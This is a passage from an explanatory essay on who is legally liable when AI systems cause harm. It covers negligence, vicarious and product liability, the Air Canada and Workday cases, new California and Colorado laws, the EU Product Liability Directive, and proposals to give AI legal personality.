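This small case has become famous, but it doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that showed it had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a defence. But it could not have defended itself by blaming the chatbot, because an AI is not a legal person under current tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an AI can't be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone. A claimant has to sue a person or an organisation, and show a legal reason why that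 defendant should pay.

### Three ways to claim for a broken leg

Suppose Birch buys a self-driving forklift. It takes a corner too tightly in the loading bay and breaks the leg of Sam, a visiting lorry driver, who loses £20,000 in wages. Sam has three main ways to claim.

| Claim | Who would pay | What Sam must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Birch, the manufacturer or both | The firm was careless, and its carelessness caused a foreseeable injury |
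| Vicarious liability | Birch | Someone working for Birch wronged him in the course of their job |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | The forklift was defective, and the defect injured him |

To prove negligence, he must generally show that the firm owed him a duty of care and breached it, that he wouldn't have been hurt otherwise, that this kind of injury was foreseeable, and that he suffered a loss. He might succeed against Birch if supervisors had seen the forklift cut corners and nobody had marked out a path for visitors. But if Birch had followed every instruction and had no warning of trouble, he would lose. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which also required showing that it was reasonable to rely on what the chatbot said.

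Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it chose and trained them well. If a human driver had carelessly hit Sam, Birch would normally have to pay, however careful its managers had been. A forklift isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so this claim fails unless a person was at fault, such as an operator who overrode the emergency stop. Replacing the driver with a machine therefore removes one of Sam's routes to compensation. Some legal scholars would close this gap by treating an AI like an employee, but courts would then need a standard for deciding when a machine was careless. They could compare the forklift with a careful human driver or with other self-driving forklifts, and the two comparisons might give different answers.

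Under strict product liability, Sam has to prove that the forklift was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The accident alone doesn't prove a defect, since even a well-designed forklift may occasionally hit someone. Many American courts also expect a claimant who alleges a faulty design to describe a reasonable, safer alternative, which can be expensive when the design is a trained model.

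American courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

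Maria would rely on employment law, and perhaps on discrimination law if her illness counted as a disability. Product liability wouldn't help her, because it generally covers injury and property damage, not job loss.

### The software company that says employers decided

The most important case on automated hiring is against Workday, a company that supplies personnel software. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every application failed. He says he sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday replied that the federal laws against discrimination in hiring cover employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither.

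In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency but let most of the case continue. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent here is someone who does a job on another's behalf, and the term refers to Workday the company, not its software. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program rejected them. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

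Lin also asked about an imaginary vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be liable for deliberate racism. This gap would be only legal, because the vendor would still plainly deserve blame. Lin thought Congress had already closed it by including agents in the definition.

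Mobley's remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, which doesn't require intent to discriminate. He must identify a specific hiring practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage to a protected group. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article, explains that an employer can defend itself by proving that the practice is job-related and necessary for its business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less harm.

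In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action, which it says could include millions of applicants. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

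Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". UnitedHealth similarly says that its doctors made the decisions about patients' care. Both companies blame people instead of the software, which is the opposite of what Birch's director would like to do. If employers could blame Workday's software and Workday could blame the employers, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue.

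Workday's argument could still be right, since its customers choose which features to switch on and how to set them up. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak without the rates for each group, because most applications to any employer end that way.

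Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that the age group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI, not those whom an employer screened only by criteria it chose itself. If a court applied the same distinction to Birch, the director's rule that every absence counts would be Birch's own act. The developer would be at greater legal risk if its model had learned by itself to mark down people with hospital letters.

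### California removes one excuse and keeps others

In California, a defendant may not argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

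Suppose Sam had his accident in California. Birch couldn't argue that the forklift chose its own route and was therefore the only cause of his injury. But it could argue that:

- Sam had already broken his leg before the forklift touched him (causation).
- Nobody could have expected the forklift to cut a corner after 10,000 safe trips (foreseeability).
- The manufacturer hid a fault, or Sam climbed over a barrier (the fault of others).

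These arguments can be hard to separate from the banned one. "The forklift did it by itself" and "we couldn't have known what the forklift would do" may rest on the same evidence. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier version of the bill because they feared it would keep out any evidence about an AI's behaviour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and defendants could still present relevant evidence. The final law makes this explicit.

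California has barred defendants from using step 3 of the laundering argument, that the system made the decision, to escape liability. They can still use part of step 4, on control and foresight. A defendant can argue, as Matthias did about his lifts, that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do, but it has to show this with evidence about the particular harm.

The ban may have only a modest practical effect. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the banned argument. Its one example of an attempt was *Moffatt*, and its source was a BBC article that attributed Rivers's words to the airline. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said that it wouldn't make a claimant's case easier to prove. But a ban could matter in front of a jury, since mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI in a quarter of their judgements.

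Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law, in force since 1 October 2026, similarly stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. A system counts if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, so Birch couldn't avoid the law just because Ivo clicks the final button.

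Most of its duties concern information. A developer must tell deployers about a system's known limitations, which would have covered the missing absence codes at Birch. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. Ivo, who didn't open Maria's file, would fail this test. But a deployer has to offer a review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", and Birch might argue that opening hundreds of files goes beyond that.

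The law also deals with lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination rules where a covered system materially influenced the decision. The legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, explains that the law creates no new right to sue but sets out how to allocate fault between developers and deployers. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, each side's share depends on its relative responsibility. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that neither can shift responsibility for these claims to the other by contract. A standard clause making the customer responsible for every decision wouldn't protect the developer.

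Dividing fault fairly doesn't guarantee that the victim gets paid in full. Suppose a court in Colorado awards Maria $100,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault and Birch 40%, but the developer is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, which lawyers call proportionate liability, she gets $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from Birch, which would then have to try to recover the developer's share. Lathrop GPM says the new law doesn't extend joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

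Nguyen and colleagues want joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, partly because jurors sometimes shift the AI's share of blame to a user who may have no money. This would protect victims better, but a firm that was 10% at fault could have to pay all the damages. The rule is easier to defend as a way to decide who bears the risk that another defendant can't pay than as a measure of what the firm did wrong.

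The duties begin on 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay them. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already on hold because of the suit. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the duties, has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses can't rely on this promise because it isn't binding.

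### The European Union makes the manufacturer pay

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The revised directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

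In an EU country, Sam would have to prove that the forklift was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. That answers Matthias's worry about who should pay when a learning machine causes harm, without treating the manufacturer as at fault.

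One defence manufacturers still have is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. It is harder to establish than a plea of ignorance, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from the manufacturer's own software update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

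Birch wouldn't normally be liable under the directive, because it only uses the forklift. Birch could be liable if it substantially modified the forklift outside the manufacturer's control and then put it back into use. Sam could still sue Birch for negligence under national law.

The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and damage to data they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. Maria therefore couldn't use it to recover her wages, although the same developer might owe Sam compensation for a broken leg. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in some claims involving AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

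### When nobody has the evidence

A claimant can have a good legal case and still be unable to prove it. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an automated decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources and business rules that different companies control. A firm's records may show what went into the AI and what came out, but not which version of the model it used, what instructions the model received, or what score counted as a pass. If the developer updated Birch's system in April, it might be impossible to reconstruct why it picked Maria in March.

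*Mobley* shows how evidence can become scattered. Strydom reports that Mobley and the other claimants wanted Workday to produce the job applicants' records stored in its customers' accounts. The judge refused to order this because the records belong to the employers and Workday's contracts stop it from freely opening the accounts. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool confidential because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. Workday now argues that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. That may be true, and claimants should have to prove their case. But they have the least access to the evidence they need, and some may not know whether an AI read their application.

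Rivers dealt with a small version of this problem in *Moffatt*. Air Canada was in the best position to say what the reduced fare would have been, but it offered no evidence. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

The European directive applies similar reasoning to products. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If a case is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

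These presumptions are reasonable when a firm has the evidence or could easily have kept it, but less fair to a small deployer whose supplier refuses to share anything. Colorado addresses the problem earlier by requiring developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, which may include the version of the system. Birch could also require access to such records in its contract for the software. A director who doesn't ask for this access may later say truthfully that he can't explain a dismissal, but that will be partly his own doing.

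### Should an AI be able to owe money?

Some people would let an AI be a defendant by giving it legal personality. Legal personality is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, which includes being able to own property and be sued. Companies have it, so it doesn't require feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they cause.

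Supporters of legal personality for AI agents can argue that it would make compensation simpler. If an agent uses one company's model, another's tools and a third's data, a victim may spend years finding out whom to sue. Under this proposal, the victim could sue the agent, which would pay from its own fund or insurance, and the companies could argue afterwards about who should refill the fund.

Critics worry that owners would use the AI to protect themselves. The California committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that could let those who profit from an AI avoid liability for the harm it does. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly argued in 2017 that people might use artificial persons to escape their obligations. Krook considered holding AI agents themselves responsible for crimes and found the idea unsatisfying in practice.

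The danger depends on how much money the AI has and whether victims can also sue its owner. Suppose Birch turns its forklift into a legal person with a fund of £50,000, and the forklift causes £200,000 of injuries. If the fund is the victims' only source of compensation, they get a quarter of what they are owed. If they can also sue Birch when it was at fault, or if the law makes Birch top up the fund, the forklift's legal status does not leave them worse off.

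But then it isn't clear what the status adds. Many countries require insurance for cars, and victims can claim on it, without making cars legal persons. The status might still help when an AI has no traceable owner, the case that Leibo and colleagues compared to arrested ships, but a compulsory fund might do as well. The European Parliament had changed its mind by 2020, when it said that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, and the American states of Idaho and Utah have banned legal personality for AI.

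### Owing money without being to blame

Suppose two manufacturers each sell a forklift with the same defect. One tested its machine as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect but missed the fault. The other found the fault and hid the results to avoid delaying the launch. Under strict liability, each might owe an injured driver the same £20,000. It is fair to make the careful manufacturer pay because it profits from the product, but its liability doesn't mean its engineers behaved badly. The other manufacturer also lied about a danger, which would have been just as dishonest if nobody had been hurt.

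Even when a tribunal finds an organisation negligent, it may not identify who was at fault. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless but didn't say whether the fault lay with an engineer, a manager who had cut the testing budget, or someone who had forgotten to update a page. He didn't need to, because the airline would owe Moffatt the same amount in each case.

Many claims also end before a court makes any findings. If Maria accepts £20,000 from Birch, the agreement may say that the firm admits no wrongdoing and that she can't discuss the case. The money could pay her rent for months, but she might never learn whether the director knew that people in hospital would lose their jobs.
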